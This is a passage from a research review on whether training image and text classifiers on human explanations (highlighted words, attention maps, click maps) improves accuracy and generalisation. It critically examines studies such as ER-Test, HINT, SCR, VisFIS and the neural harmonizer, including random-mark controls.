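| e-SNLI, accuracy | 89.7% | 88.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% |
| e-SNLI, F1 with human marks | – | 40.6 | 58.7 | 59.6 |

On MultiRC, training on highlighted words doubled the extractor's F1 but left accuracy the same. The extractor found only 53% of the highlighted words, and the deletion experiment suggests a model needs to find about 60% to benefit. The best variant found 78%. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell as the extractor's choices became more like people's.

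Carton, Kanoria and Tan tried four changes and estimated the effect of each with a regression across all the variants they trained. Giving marked words more weight in the loss helped most, adding 1.7 points on MultiRC and 0.7 on FEVER. Another change tagged words as important or unimportant but let the predictor read all of them, so it could still use important words that had been tagged as unimportant. This added 1.2 points on MultiRC and 0.6 on FEVER but lowered the e-SNLI score by 1 point. Selecting whole sentences instead of single words helped only on MultiRC, by 1.5 points.

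The fourth change was to ignore the marks on any text where the highlighted words alone led to a wrong answer. This had no clear effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two collections, perhaps because it left the extractor with fewer examples.

The best variants significantly outperform plain BERT on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI. Their gains may be somewhat inflated, because each was the best of 36 or 72 variants. All of them used the tags, so their predictors could read the unmarked words, and the improvement doesn't show that the predictors ignored those words.

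### Tests on new kinds of text

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, looked for gains outside the training distribution. They trained BigBird, a small language model that can read long texts, with attribution losses on SST and e-SNLI, and then tested it in three ways:

- Unseen datasets have the same task but different texts. A model trained on sentences from film reviews had to classify product reviews from Amazon, restaurant reviews from Yelp and full-length film reviews.
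- Contrast sets contain texts that people have edited slightly to change their meaning, for example from "big dog" to "small dog". A model is consistent on a text if it gets the original and all its edited versions right.
- Functional tests use sentences written from templates to check one ability at a time, such as handling negation or typing errors.

Joshi and colleagues compared three ways of computing attributions and six ways of measuring their distance from the marks. Mean absolute error, which averages the differences between marks and attributions, worked best for sentiment. The results below use this measure.

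| Test | Labels only | With marks, gradients | With marks, attention | With a word list, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, in-distribution accuracy | 94.2% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Amazon, accuracy | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| Yelp, accuracy | 92.1% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| Long film reviews, accuracy | 89.8% | 95.5% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| Edited film reviews, consistency | 73.9% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 83.5% |

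Accuracy hardly changed in-distribution but rose by 1 to 6 points on unseen reviews. For inference, the F1 of models trained on e-SNLI also rose on MNLI, a more varied collection, from 46.2 to as much as 55.3 with gradients. Consistency on contrast sets for inference stayed close to the baseline of 17%. In the functional tests, the gradient versions failed less often than the labels-only model, and the attention versions had mixed results.

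These averages come from only three training runs each, and the runs varied widely. On long film reviews, the labels-only model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which is more than the gain. Joshi and colleagues report significant gains for the gradient version in the table. But p-values calculated from their published averages and standard deviations are about 0.12 to 0.15 on the three unseen review collections, well above their threshold of 0.05. The largest gains on MNLI do meet that threshold. However, the labels-only model was fairly weak at inference, which left it more room to improve. Its F1 on e-SNLI was 76, whereas Carton, Kanoria and Tan's plain BERT had an accuracy of almost 90%.

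The last column of the table raises doubts about how much the human marks contributed. There, Joshi and colleagues replaced the marks with a general list of about 170,000 words and phrases that express sentiment, and treated any word on the list as marked. This required no annotation time and worked about as well as the marks on unseen reviews and contrast sets, although it did worse on most functional tests. Even the SST marks probably come from a program, because Joshi and colleagues credit them to Carton, Rathore and Tan, who proposed a heuristic algorithm for deriving rationales from that collection. The sentiment results therefore show that information about which words carry sentiment can help, but not that a person has to highlight those words in each sentence.

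Marking a small part of the training data sometimes seemed to be enough. Joshi and colleagues used marks for just 5% of the SST sentences, or about 350, choosing those where the labels-only model had not relied strongly on any word. Accuracy on all three unseen collections was about as high as with marks on every sentence. But when they chose sentences at random, marking 15% of them gave 86.2% accuracy on long film reviews, compared with 92.4% from marking 5% and 89.8% from marking none. Adding marks should not make a model worse, so the drop probably reflects variation between runs. In the functional tests, no partial set of marks beat labels alone.

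### Whether the gains come from the highlighted words

If an attribution loss works as intended, the trained model should rely more on the marked words. The attribution method used in the loss can't show whether it does, because training optimises the match between that method's scores and the marks. For example, a network's top-layer attention could match the marks while its lower layers mostly determine the prediction.

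Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, therefore checked several types of attribution that the training had not targeted. They trained BigBird on SST with top-layer attention in the loss, using 15 runs per method. For each type of attribution, they calculated the AUC, the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. Random scores would give 50%.

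They also trained a version with attention rollout, which covers all layers, so matching the marks should be harder without changing how the model works. Finally, they required a rollout model to match the marks almost as closely as a network trained only to match them, and trained it to classify as well as possible within that constraint.

| | Labels only | Marks, attention | Marks, rollout | Marks, rollout, forced |
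|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 37.0 | 63.2 |
| AUC, attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.7 | 89.1 |
| AUC, gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 67.6 |
| AUC, ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 87.9 |
| AUC, DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 81.3 |
| F1 on Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 92.4 |
| F1 on IMDb | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| F1 on Amazon | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 81.4 |

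(ALTI and DecompX trace how information from each word moves through the whole network.)

When the loss used attention, the match between attention and the highlights more than doubled, but the match for the other methods barely changed, apart from a modest rise in ALTI. This suggests the model had mostly learned to display the right attention. When the loss used rollout, the model barely learned to follow the highlights, and even its rollout scores hardly changed. It still did about as well on new reviews as the model trained with attention, which is the strongest sign that the small gains don't depend on the highlighted words.

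Only the forced model matched the marks by every method, which suggests that it did rely more on the marked words. It was also the least accurate of the four. Its F1 fell by 2 to 2.5 points on these unseen collections and by about 3 on the SST test set. Ferreira and colleagues also found no correlation across individual runs between how well a model's attributions matched the marks and how well it classified new text.

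The gains were also much smaller than in *ER-Test*. On Yelp, the same kind of training had raised accuracy by 2.7 points over three runs, but here it raised F1 by 0.7 points over 15 runs. Most of the improvement came about because fewer runs generalised badly, rather than because every run did better.

It is unclear why the marks should prevent bad runs. An extra loss term may stabilise training whatever it contains, and Ferreira and colleagues did not run a control with randomly placed marks. It is also unclear why forcing a model to rely on the marks makes it less accurate. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the marks may leave out useful evidence, or that attention rollout may impose an unsuitable way of processing the text. Their experiments cover one model and one task, so highlights might work differently for inference, where Joshi and colleagues found their largest gains.

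### Training models to write explanations

People can also explain an answer in a sentence of their own. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested whether training models to give an answer and then write such an explanation made them less dependent on shortcuts. They used six models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters.

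One of their tests used questions on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In SNLI, the inference dataset that e-SNLI extends, "nobody" appears unusually often in contradictions, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a question contains the word. The hard test questions contain such words but have a different label.

With 1,000 training examples, explanations raised the accuracy of a medium-sized GPT-2 on the hard inference questions by 3.6 points. With 50,000 examples, they lowered it by 1.4 points. The smaller BART model gained 1.4 points with 1,000 examples and lost 2.8 with 100,000. Within each family, the larger model usually gained more or lost less. The results for common-sense questions were less regular, and most of the gains on hard questions were within the margin of error.

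Ross, Peters and Marasović also ran a control that the highlighting experiments lack. They trained the larger BART on 1,000 explanations, shuffled so that each was paired with a different example. Real explanations raised its accuracy on the hard questions by 2.0 points, while shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5, so the content of the explanations mattered. The kind of explanation mattered too. On common-sense questions, training on explanations of why the correct answer was right raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points, but training on explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1.

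This result doesn't transfer directly to highlights, which can only mark words already in the text. A written explanation can add knowledge, such as the fact that a family can't play in the tide and sit down to dinner at the same time.

All these experiments used small models: a support vector machine, the encoders BERT and BigBird, and text generators with fewer than a billion parameters. They don't show how highlights would affect a current large language model. Such a model can already identify words that express praise or abuse, so highlights may add little. But larger models made better use of written explanations, at least in the range of sizes that Ross, Peters and Marasović tested.

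### Little data, known shortcuts and complete highlights

The best evidence that human explanations help when data are scarce comes from written explanations. Carton, Kanoria and Tan's gains from highlights were largest on the smallest dataset: 3.1 points on MultiRC (32,091 examples), 1.3 on FEVER (76,051) and 0.4 on e-SNLI (568,939). But MultiRC was also the only one of the three on which, before any extra training, the model did better with the highlighted text alone than with the full text, so dataset size may not explain the larger gain.

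Joshi and colleagues tested label scarcity more directly. They started with 1,000 labelled sentences and compared using extra annotation time for labels or for highlights. On unseen reviews, half an hour of highlighting (16 sentences) worked about as well as 24 hours of labelling (615 new sentences). This is hard to believe, especially as small numbers of new labels slightly lowered accuracy. The time estimates are also doubtful. Crowd workers took an average of 141 seconds to label one sentence, whereas the four people Zaidan and colleagues timed took 28 to 104 seconds for an entire review. With 48 hours of annotation, labels did better than highlights on the contrast sets, and labels with highlights did best.

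When developers know the shortcut in advance, they can mark the words a model should ignore. Hate-speech classifiers often react to words such as "Muslim" or "gay" regardless of the rest of the post. Joshi and colleagues marked all such words as unimportant and trained a classifier on posts from a white-supremacist forum. For each group, they measured how far the false-alarm rate on posts mentioning that group differed from the overall rate, then added up the differences.

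A loss that only requires important words to outrank unimportant ones reduced this total from 1.09 to 0.59 on posts from Gab and from 1.64 to 0.92 on tweets. Accuracy on the Gab posts rose from 89.4% to 92.8%. The four other losses tested increased the total on both collections, so only one of five methods succeeded, again with three runs each. The evidence also comes from a word list rather than from highlights on individual posts, which suggests that correcting a known shortcut may not require much annotation.

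The main evidence that highlights should be complete is Carton, Kanoria and Tan's deletion experiment. It shows that missing words hurt a model that can read only the highlights, but they did not compare models trained on complete and incomplete highlights. How much completeness matters probably depends on the loss. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they need not mark everything, and the classifier still improved. Their constraint requires highlighted phrases to count as evidence but does not restrict the use of other words, so a missed phrase only gives the model less guidance. A loss that penalises reliance on unmarked words also discourages the model from using relevant phrases that annotators missed.

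## Does the human content of attention maps matter in visual question answering?

The human content of attention maps explains almost none of the gains that researchers first credited to it in visual question answering. Random maps improved the same models just as much. A later method benefited from correct marks, but its clearest gains came from program-generated marks. With human-made maps, it gained about two points in one experiment and nothing in another.

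### When common answers change

A model can answer many questions about pictures without using the picture. If "no" is the usual answer to a certain type of question in the training data, a model can learn to answer "no" to every question of that type. VQA-CP, a dataset that Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2018, lowers the scores of models that do this. CP stands for "changing priors", where a prior is how common each answer is regardless of the picture. The dataset redistributes existing questions so that the common answers to each type differ between training and test. In its second version, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in the test.

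Suppose 70% of yes/no questions in training have the answer "no", but only 30% in the test do. A model that always answers "no" is right 70% of the time in training and 30% in the test, while a model that picks "yes" or "no" at random is right half the time in both. Switching from the first model to the second lowers training accuracy by 20 points and raises test accuracy by 20, although neither model uses the images.

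Most of the experiments used UpDn, a 2018 network that takes a list of detected objects and uses attention to weight them. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) measured its accuracy on VQA-CP in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. It scored 84.0% on the training questions and 40.1% on the test questions. Its accuracy on the yes/no test questions was 41.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

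### HINT and SCR

Two methods from 2019 were designed to fix this by training UpDn to rely on the regions that people consider important. Both papers reported gains of 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP. HINT, by Selvaraju and colleagues, applies a ranking loss to human attention maps. SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning), by Wu and Mooney, only needs each region to be labeled important or unimportant. Its best results came from regions identified through people's written explanations.

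SCR penalises the model in two cases. Suppose the right answer is "tennis" and the important region is the racket. The first penalty applies if another region, such as the fence, affects the score for "tennis" more than the racket does. The second applies if the region that most strongly supports "tennis" supports a wrong answer, such as "badminton", even more strongly.

Both explanations for the gains were plausible at the time. If a model has to use the racket, it is less likely to fall back on the most common answer. But an extra loss, whatever it contains, can disturb what a network has learned.

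### Random and inverted maps

Shrestha and colleagues separated these explanations by repeating the training with meaningless marks. They took a trained UpDn and trained it further with HINT or SCR, using only the questions that had marks. For HINT, these were the 9% of questions for which Das and colleagues' workers had sharpened blurred pictures. They then replaced the human scores in three ways:

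- Inverted scores are one minus the human score, so the region that people found most important becomes the least important.
- Fixed random scores are numbers between 0 and 1 that stay the same throughout training.
- Changing random scores are drawn again on every pass through the data, so the model never has a stable region to learn.

They also tried a penalty that uses no maps at all. The table gives averages over five runs.

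| Further training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Yes/no | Numbers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, inverted maps | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 | 47.1 |
| HINT, fixed random maps | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human marks | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, inverted marks | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 11.5 | 46.4 |
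| SCR, fixed random marks | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Penalty without maps | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

HINT gained 8.1 points over UpDn with human maps and 8.0 with random maps. The human content of the maps therefore accounts for 0.1 points of HINT's 8.1-point gain, and for none of SCR's 9.0-point gain. Changing the random scores on every pass made no difference either. HINT scored 48.1% and SCR scored 49.2%.

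None of the differences between human, inverted and random maps were statistically significant, but every version differed clearly from UpDn. HINT with human maps and HINT with fixed random maps were both right or both wrong on 90.9% of the test questions. Two versions with different random maps matched on 96.9%, so the human maps did change some answers, but they didn't improve overall accuracy.

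### Forgetting the common answers

Nearly all the improvement came from yes/no questions, where HINT raised accuracy by 24 points, compared with 0.3 points on "other" questions, such as what a swimmer is doing. Accuracy on counting questions, which should benefit most from looking at the right objects, stayed below 15% with every method.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training made the model lose what it had learned about how common each answer was. This also explains why training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points under HINT and SCR, since answer frequencies were useful in training. The same methods lowered accuracy on VQAv2, a related dataset in which the common answers stay the same between training and test. UpDn scored 64.4% on it, while HINT and SCR with human marks both scored 61.3%.

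If forgetting is what helps, any mild disturbance should work. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues designed a loss that pushes every answer towards zero:

total loss = loss against the correct answers + λ × loss against a list of zeros

UpDn gives each possible answer its own score. The second term lowers all the scores, including the correct answer's, so it penalises the model whether it is right or wrong. It also lowers high scores the most, and in a model that has learned the common answers, those answers will often have the high scores. Applying the term to 1% of the training questions raised test accuracy to 48.9%, more than HINT achieved with human maps.

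Shrestha and colleagues recommend that researchers report training accuracy along with test accuracy, because a model that used the relevant regions should do well on both. Low training accuracy is a useful warning sign, but requiring high accuracy on both is too strict. A model that stopped guessing common answers would lose some training accuracy even if it used the relevant regions, because those guesses are often right on the training data. The stronger evidence against HINT and SCR is that the random marks worked equally well.

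### Limits of the control

The control shows that HINT and SCR worked for a different reason than the one their inventors gave. It can't show that human maps contain nothing useful, because the models had hardly learned the maps. The rank correlation between HINT's region scores and the human maps was 0.01 before training with maps, 0.05 after training with random maps, and only 0.10 after training with human maps. For 70% of the questions that HINT answered correctly, the region that most influenced the answer was not among the three most relevant regions.

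The equal totals for SCR also hide differences between question types. On "other" questions, SCR scored 48.0% with human marks and 45.1% with random marks, while on yes/no questions random marks were ahead by 4.4 points. The human marks may have helped on the "other" questions, which are harder to guess. Alternatively, random marks may have disturbed the network more, since SCR lost more training accuracy with them, and this would help on yes/no questions and hurt on the others. The penalty without maps supports the second explanation, because it scored 47.8% on "other" questions, almost as much as SCR with human marks.

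On VQAv2, HINT scored 1.8 points higher with human maps than with fixed random maps, so human maps may have reduced accuracy less than random ones did. The penalty without maps reduced accuracy even less, with a score of 62.6%.

### VisFIS and its control

Ying and colleagues accepted this criticism and designed VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision) to make better use of the marks. It adds four objectives to the ordinary loss for wrong answers. The sufficiency objective trains the model with the unmarked regions hidden, and the uncertainty objective trains it with the marked regions hidden. The alignment objective matches the model's gradients to the marks, and the invariance objective penalises gradients outside them, much as Ross and colleagues' loss did.

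The VisFIS experiments used three datasets whose marks of relevant evidence come from different sources. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, so the program that made them also supplies an exact mask for each question. GQA has real photographs in which people annotated the objects, but a program wrote the questions and identified the objects needed to answer each one. Only VQA-HAT has marks that people made to show what they needed to answer a question.

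For each dataset, Ying and colleagues built an out-of-distribution test in the style of VQA-CP. They grouped questions by their first few words and assigned most of each group to one side of the split. For VQA-HAT, they scored only questions of the "other" type, so a model couldn't score higher just by losing a preference for answering "no".

| Out-of-distribution accuracy, UpDn | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
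|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Randomly hidden regions, no marks | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS, correct marks | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |
| Gain over the best method without marks | 4.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

VisFIS also improved in-distribution accuracy, by 1.1 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.0 on GQA and 0.8 on VQA-HAT. HINT and SCR did not significantly beat training without marks on any of these datasets. This is consistent with the finding that most of their earlier gains came from yes/no questions.

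VisFIS with random marks did worse than training on labels alone on every dataset, so its gains with correct marks can't come from a general disturbance of the network. But the gap between correct and random marks, 10.5 points on CLEVR-XAI, overstates the benefit of correct marks, because random marks do harm. With them, VisFIS hides the same arbitrary regions of a picture throughout training, yet still teaches the model to give the correct answer. When the hidden regions contain the evidence, the model can get the answer right only by guessing or memorising.

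Training that hides different random regions each time and uses no marks is a fairer baseline. On CLEVR-XAI, it gained 2.3 points over training with labels only. The sufficiency objective with correct marks gained 4.1 points, so more than half of its benefit could be achieved without knowing where the evidence was. The gains in the last row of the table already account for the effect of random hiding.

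Ying and colleagues also replaced the marks with random ones in one objective at a time, leaving the other three correct:

| Objective with random marks | Out-of-distribution accuracy, CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8 |
| Sufficiency | 36.7 |
| Alignment | 39.6 |
| Uncertainty | 41.9 |
| Invariance | 44.2 |

The invariance penalty, the objective closest to the loss that started this line of research, worked just as well with random marks as with human ones. Its benefit here seems to come entirely from smoothing the model. The benefit of alignment did depend on the marks. Used alone, alignment gained 4.8 points over training on labels only, while HINT, which also aligns gradients but compares rankings, gained 1.2. The form of the loss can therefore determine whether a model benefits from the same marks.

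### Exact masks and human maps

The gains shrink from 4.7 points with exact masks to 3.1 with boxes and 1.9 with human maps. This comparison doesn't show that errors in human marks caused the drop of about 3 points, because the datasets also differ in their pictures, questions, number of possible answers and number of training questions (83,000 in CLEVR-XAI, 101,000 in GQA and 36,000 in VQA-HAT). CLEVR-XAI also has an advantage because Ying and colleagues chose all the settings for VisFIS on it. A clean test would add errors like those people make to CLEVR-XAI's exact masks and keep everything else the same.

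The size of the gain also depends on how the questions are split. In the main experiment, VisFIS beat label-only training on CLEVR-XAI by 7.0 points. In three other random splits of the same dataset, it won by 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points, so the 7.0-point gain came from an unusually favourable split. The differences between datasets could also be partly due to chance in how the questions were split.

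Stronger models may gain less. LXMERT, a network first trained on many pictures and captions, scored 73.8% without marks on the same CLEVR-XAI test, and VisFIS raised this by 1.1 points. Ying and colleagues could not test LXMERT fairly on the other two datasets because its earlier training had included their data.

### Plausible explanations and correct answers

If the marks help by making a model use the same evidence as people, models with more plausible explanations should be more accurate. Across the models that Ying and colleagues trained on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation was weak (0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19). VisFIS was the most accurate of these models, but its explanations matched the marks less well (a rank correlation of 0.23) than those of the model trained only on labels (0.29).

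The pattern was clearer for individual answers. Ying and colleagues used deletion tests to group about 4 million predictions by how faithful their explanations were. Among predictions with faithful explanations, about 90% were correct when the explanation matched the marks as closely as possible, compared with about 12.5% when it matched them as poorly as possible. When the explanation was unfaithful, the match had essentially no relationship with accuracy. The other datasets showed the same pattern, though sometimes more weakly.

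This makes sense because when a faithful explanation points at the wrong object, the model used the wrong object and will usually answer incorrectly. An unfaithful explanation can point anywhere without affecting the answer. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship need not be causal. For instance, easy questions could produce both correct answers and explanations that match the marks.

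They also asked whether three measures of a model's reasoning could predict its accuracy on out-of-distribution data: whether it answered correctly from the marked regions alone, became uncertain without them, and ignored changes elsewhere. In-distribution accuracy correlated with out-of-distribution accuracy at 0.86, and adding the three measures did not improve the prediction. A developer who wants to know whether a model will generalise would therefore learn more from its accuracy on held-out questions than from these measures.

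### Missing objects

All of the methods above assume that the relevant object is among the model's inputs, but Reich and Schultz (2024) found in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that it often isn't. UpDn and LXMERT receive the output of an object detector instead of the picture, and detectors miss objects or mislabel them. In GQA, the detector supplied everything relevant for only 30% of training questions and 26% of out-of-distribution test questions. If the detector mislabels a cow, an explanation loss trains the model to base the answer "cow" on the wrong description.

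Researchers usually match marks to detected objects by location, which makes this worse because any object whose box overlaps the marked area enough counts as relevant. In GQA's training set, this method produced an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question. When Reich and Schultz also required the object's name and attributes to match, only 2.6 remained, so more than half of the targets had been wrong.

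To measure the effect, they represented each detected object by its name, attributes and position, so that they could read and edit these descriptions. During training they corrected relevant objects that the detector had mislabelled and added those it had missed. They did not correct the test inputs, but they also reported accuracy on the questions for which the detector had found everything relevant.

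| Out-of-distribution accuracy on questions with all relevant objects, UpDn on GQA | Uncorrected training, matched by location | Corrected training, matched by location | Corrected training, matched by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| Attention alignment | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |

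(The two entries for training without marks in the corrected columns are the same model.)

VisFIS gained 1.7 points over training without marks with uncorrected inputs and 6.3 points with corrected ones. Even attention alignment, which earlier studies had dismissed, went from a small loss to a gain of 3.6 points. On the full test, which includes questions with missing objects, correcting the inputs raised the gain from VisFIS from 0.9 to 3.3 points.

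Reich and Schultz didn't run a random-mark control, so some of these gains could come from a general effect of the extra losses. The last two columns are a partial substitute because they differ only in which objects count as relevant, and all four methods did better with the more accurate marks. With LXMERT the difference was larger for VisFIS, which scored 68.5% with marks matched by location and 72.7% with marks matched by content. LXMERT scored 69.9% without marks, so the less accurate marks lowered its accuracy. But HINT lowered LXMERT's accuracy with either kind of mark.

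Correcting the inputs improved UpDn by 6.6 points without an explanation loss, slightly more than the further gain from adding VisFIS. Developers can't simply adopt this method, since the corrections require a full description of each scene and a list of the objects needed to answer each question.

The results were much less encouraging for the real human maps in VQA-HAT, where the corrected set-up brought no consistent benefit. With the detector's uncorrected objects, out-of-distribution accuracy was 24.4% for training without marks and 24.1% for VisFIS. With corrected objects, it was 25.7% and 24.9%. Individual runs varied around these averages by 1.5 to 3 points, which is more than the differences between them. The gain that Ying and colleagues had found on this dataset disappeared, although the two experiments used different descriptions of the objects and slightly different sets of questions.

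With VisFIS and uncorrected inputs, the model relied on the relevant objects for 31% of the VQA-HAT questions where all of them were present, up from 20%, but accuracy rose by only half a point. Reich and Schultz attribute the poor results mainly to the dataset. The available annotations name only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 for GQA, and questions written by people often require common sense as well as a particular object. That may be right, but human judgments of evidence would be most needed for such questions, since a program can already mark the relevant evidence for GQA's questions.

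### Tests that don't require the right evidence

An out-of-distribution test can detect better use of evidence only if models need the evidence to pass it. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked this by counting how often models were right without relying on the relevant objects. UpDn correctly answered 44.6% of the out-of-distribution GQA questions they used, 14.9% by relying on the relevant objects and 29.7% without relying on them. LXMERT was more accurate, at 53.5%, but it also got about two-thirds of its correct answers without relying on the relevant objects. Models could also answer VQA-CP questions correctly without relying on these objects.

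This weakens both positive and negative conclusions from such tests. A method can raise accuracy without using evidence better, as HINT and SCR did, or use evidence better without a visible gain in accuracy.

Reich and Schultz built a test that changes the evidence while keeping the question the same. They took GQA questions whose answer is the name of an object, such as "cat", and edited the model's input to turn that object into another, such as a dog or a bird. This changes the correct answer, so a model that guesses from the rest of the scene will usually fail. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.1% with the original input to 16.3% with the edited input. A rule-based system designed to look up the relevant object reached 81.2%.

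Training on corrected inputs raised UpDn to 64.4% on the edited questions, without any loss term on its explanations. The corrections rely on annotations of what each question needs, so information about the evidence can help even when it comes through the training data. The experiment did not include HINT, SCR or VisFIS. Testing them with human and random maps on edited questions would show much more clearly whether human maps teach a model to use the evidence.

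### Rewarding a vision-language model

Newer models take in the picture directly and write out their reasoning before they answer. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, adapted explanation supervision to two such models, versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They calculate how much each part of the picture contributes to the answer by way of the written reasoning, and compare the resulting map with a box around the relevant region:

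saliency reward = saliency inside the box / saliency in the whole picture

The model writes eight responses to each question. Each response also earns one reward for a correct answer and another for following the required format. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Because all eight responses share the same box, a large box doesn't give any of them an advantage.

The boxes come from Visual-CoT, which combines twelve earlier datasets, including GQA and several sets of scanned documents. Gong and colleagues used 8,080 of its examples. They call the boxes human-annotated but don't report who drew them, what instructions the annotators had or how well they agreed. At least for GQA, a program can identify the relevant objects, so it is unclear how many boxes record a person's judgment about evidence.

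The saliency reward raised the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's saliency inside the box to 30.1%, compared with 25.3% after the same kind of training without the reward. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose by 1.5 points. More than half of the average gain came from a 7.2-point improvement on SalBench, where the model has to find the odd one out among similar objects. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was about 0.8 points.

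Gong and colleagues tried several variants of the reward and the saliency map but did not test random boxes. One variant rewarded only saliency, never correct answers, and its average accuracy was 0.6 points below the full method's but still above that of training without the saliency reward. The boxes may be very informative, or much of the improvement may not depend on what the reward measures, a possibility that the tests with random marks raised for HINT. Gong and colleagues note that the reward made the written reasoning shorter and more focused, and that alone might help.

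Random boxes would test this directly. A second control could put the same central box on every picture, since people's attention maps and the objects in photographs both tend towards the middle. If the central box worked as well as the annotated ones, the gain would have come from favouring the centre in general, and the annotators' judgments about each question would have added nothing.

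## Do expert masks, gaze and clicks improve image classifiers?

Training on click maps has made image classifiers more accurate on ordinary photographs, by about 1 point when training images were plentiful and by more when they were scarce. The evidence that marks help with images unlike the training data is much weaker. On chest X-rays with a misleading shortcut, the most accurate method did not rely more on the regions experts had marked, and it is doubtful that the marks caused its gain.

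### Click maps on ImageNet

Linsley and colleagues collected their click maps through the ClickMe game, whose 1,235 players usually painted the faces of animals and the fronts of vehicles. Maps from two players had a mean rank correlation of 0.58 when the players saw the same photograph and 0.18 when they saw different ones. The agreement across different photographs comes from general habits such as painting near the middle, so most of the 0.58 reflects agreement about the particular photograph. Das and colleagues' maps for visual question answering lack this comparison.

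To train on the maps, Linsley and colleagues added an attention module to ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images. The module assigns weights to the network's features at each location, and an attribution loss penalises the distance between these weights and the click map. They trained one set of models only on photographs with click maps and another on all of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. About 16% of the ImageNet photographs had maps.

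| Share of test photographs misclassified | Trained on photographs with maps | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 28.6% |
| With attention module, no marks | 53.9% | 27.3% |
| With attention module, boxes | 58.1% | 27.2% |
| With attention module, click maps | 49.3% | 26.2% |

Click maps lowered the error by 4.6 points on the smaller collection and by 1.1 points on the larger one. The gain may have shrunk because the larger collection gave the network enough examples to learn from labels alone, or because most of its photographs had no map. On the smaller collection, the attention module reduced the error by 9.8 points without any marks, about twice as much as the maps did.

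As a control, Linsley and colleagues drew a box around each click map, which preserves the rough location of the evidence but not which parts people painted. Boxes raised the error by 4.2 points on the smaller collection and made no difference on the larger one. So an extra loss doesn't help with just any map here, whereas HINT helped even when Shrestha and colleagues gave it random maps. But a box also differs from a click map in shape and size. A stricter control would pair each photograph with another photograph's click map, which keeps the typical shape and position of the marks and removes only the information specific to the photograph.

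How the click maps were used in training also mattered. When Linsley and colleagues removed the attention module and compared the maps directly with ResNet-50's features, the network's first guess was right slightly more often, but the correct category was among its top five guesses slightly less often. Its features also matched the click maps less well than the features of the network trained without maps.

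### The neural harmonizer

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used the same maps to train several kinds of network. They first correlated the maps with the input gradients of 84 existing networks. To allow for disagreement among players, they divided each correlation by 0.66, which was the correlation between the average map from one half of the players and the average map from the other half.

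A network can evidently become very accurate without its gradients resembling people's marks. Of the 84 networks, DenseNet121 matched people best, at only 38% of the human level. ConvNext, the most accurate, classified 85.8% of photographs correctly and had a match of 22%. Only half of the networks did better than a single average click map used for every photograph.

Fel and colleagues' training method, the neural harmonizer, compares the gradients with the click map at several levels of detail, so that the two can agree about the general area even if they differ in the exact pixels:

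harmonizer loss = Σ over levels i of ‖ z(model's map at level i)⁺ − z(human map at level i)⁺ ‖

Here, z rescales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because gradients and click counts have different units. The plus sign replaces negative values with 0, so the loss ignores differences among regions that are below average in both maps. Photographs without a click map contribute only the usual loss for wrong answers.

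The vision transformer ViT, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gained the most. Its match with the click maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Fel and colleagues report similar improvements for two older networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, but the accuracy of a fourth network, EfficientNetB0, hardly changed.

These comparisons leave some doubt about whether the click maps caused the gains, because Fel and colleagues trained the harmonized networks with their own recipe, while the unharmonized ones used their developers' published weights. They checked that their recipe without click maps matched the published accuracy for ResNet50 and VGG16. They don't describe the same check for ViT, so part of its gain could come from the recipe.

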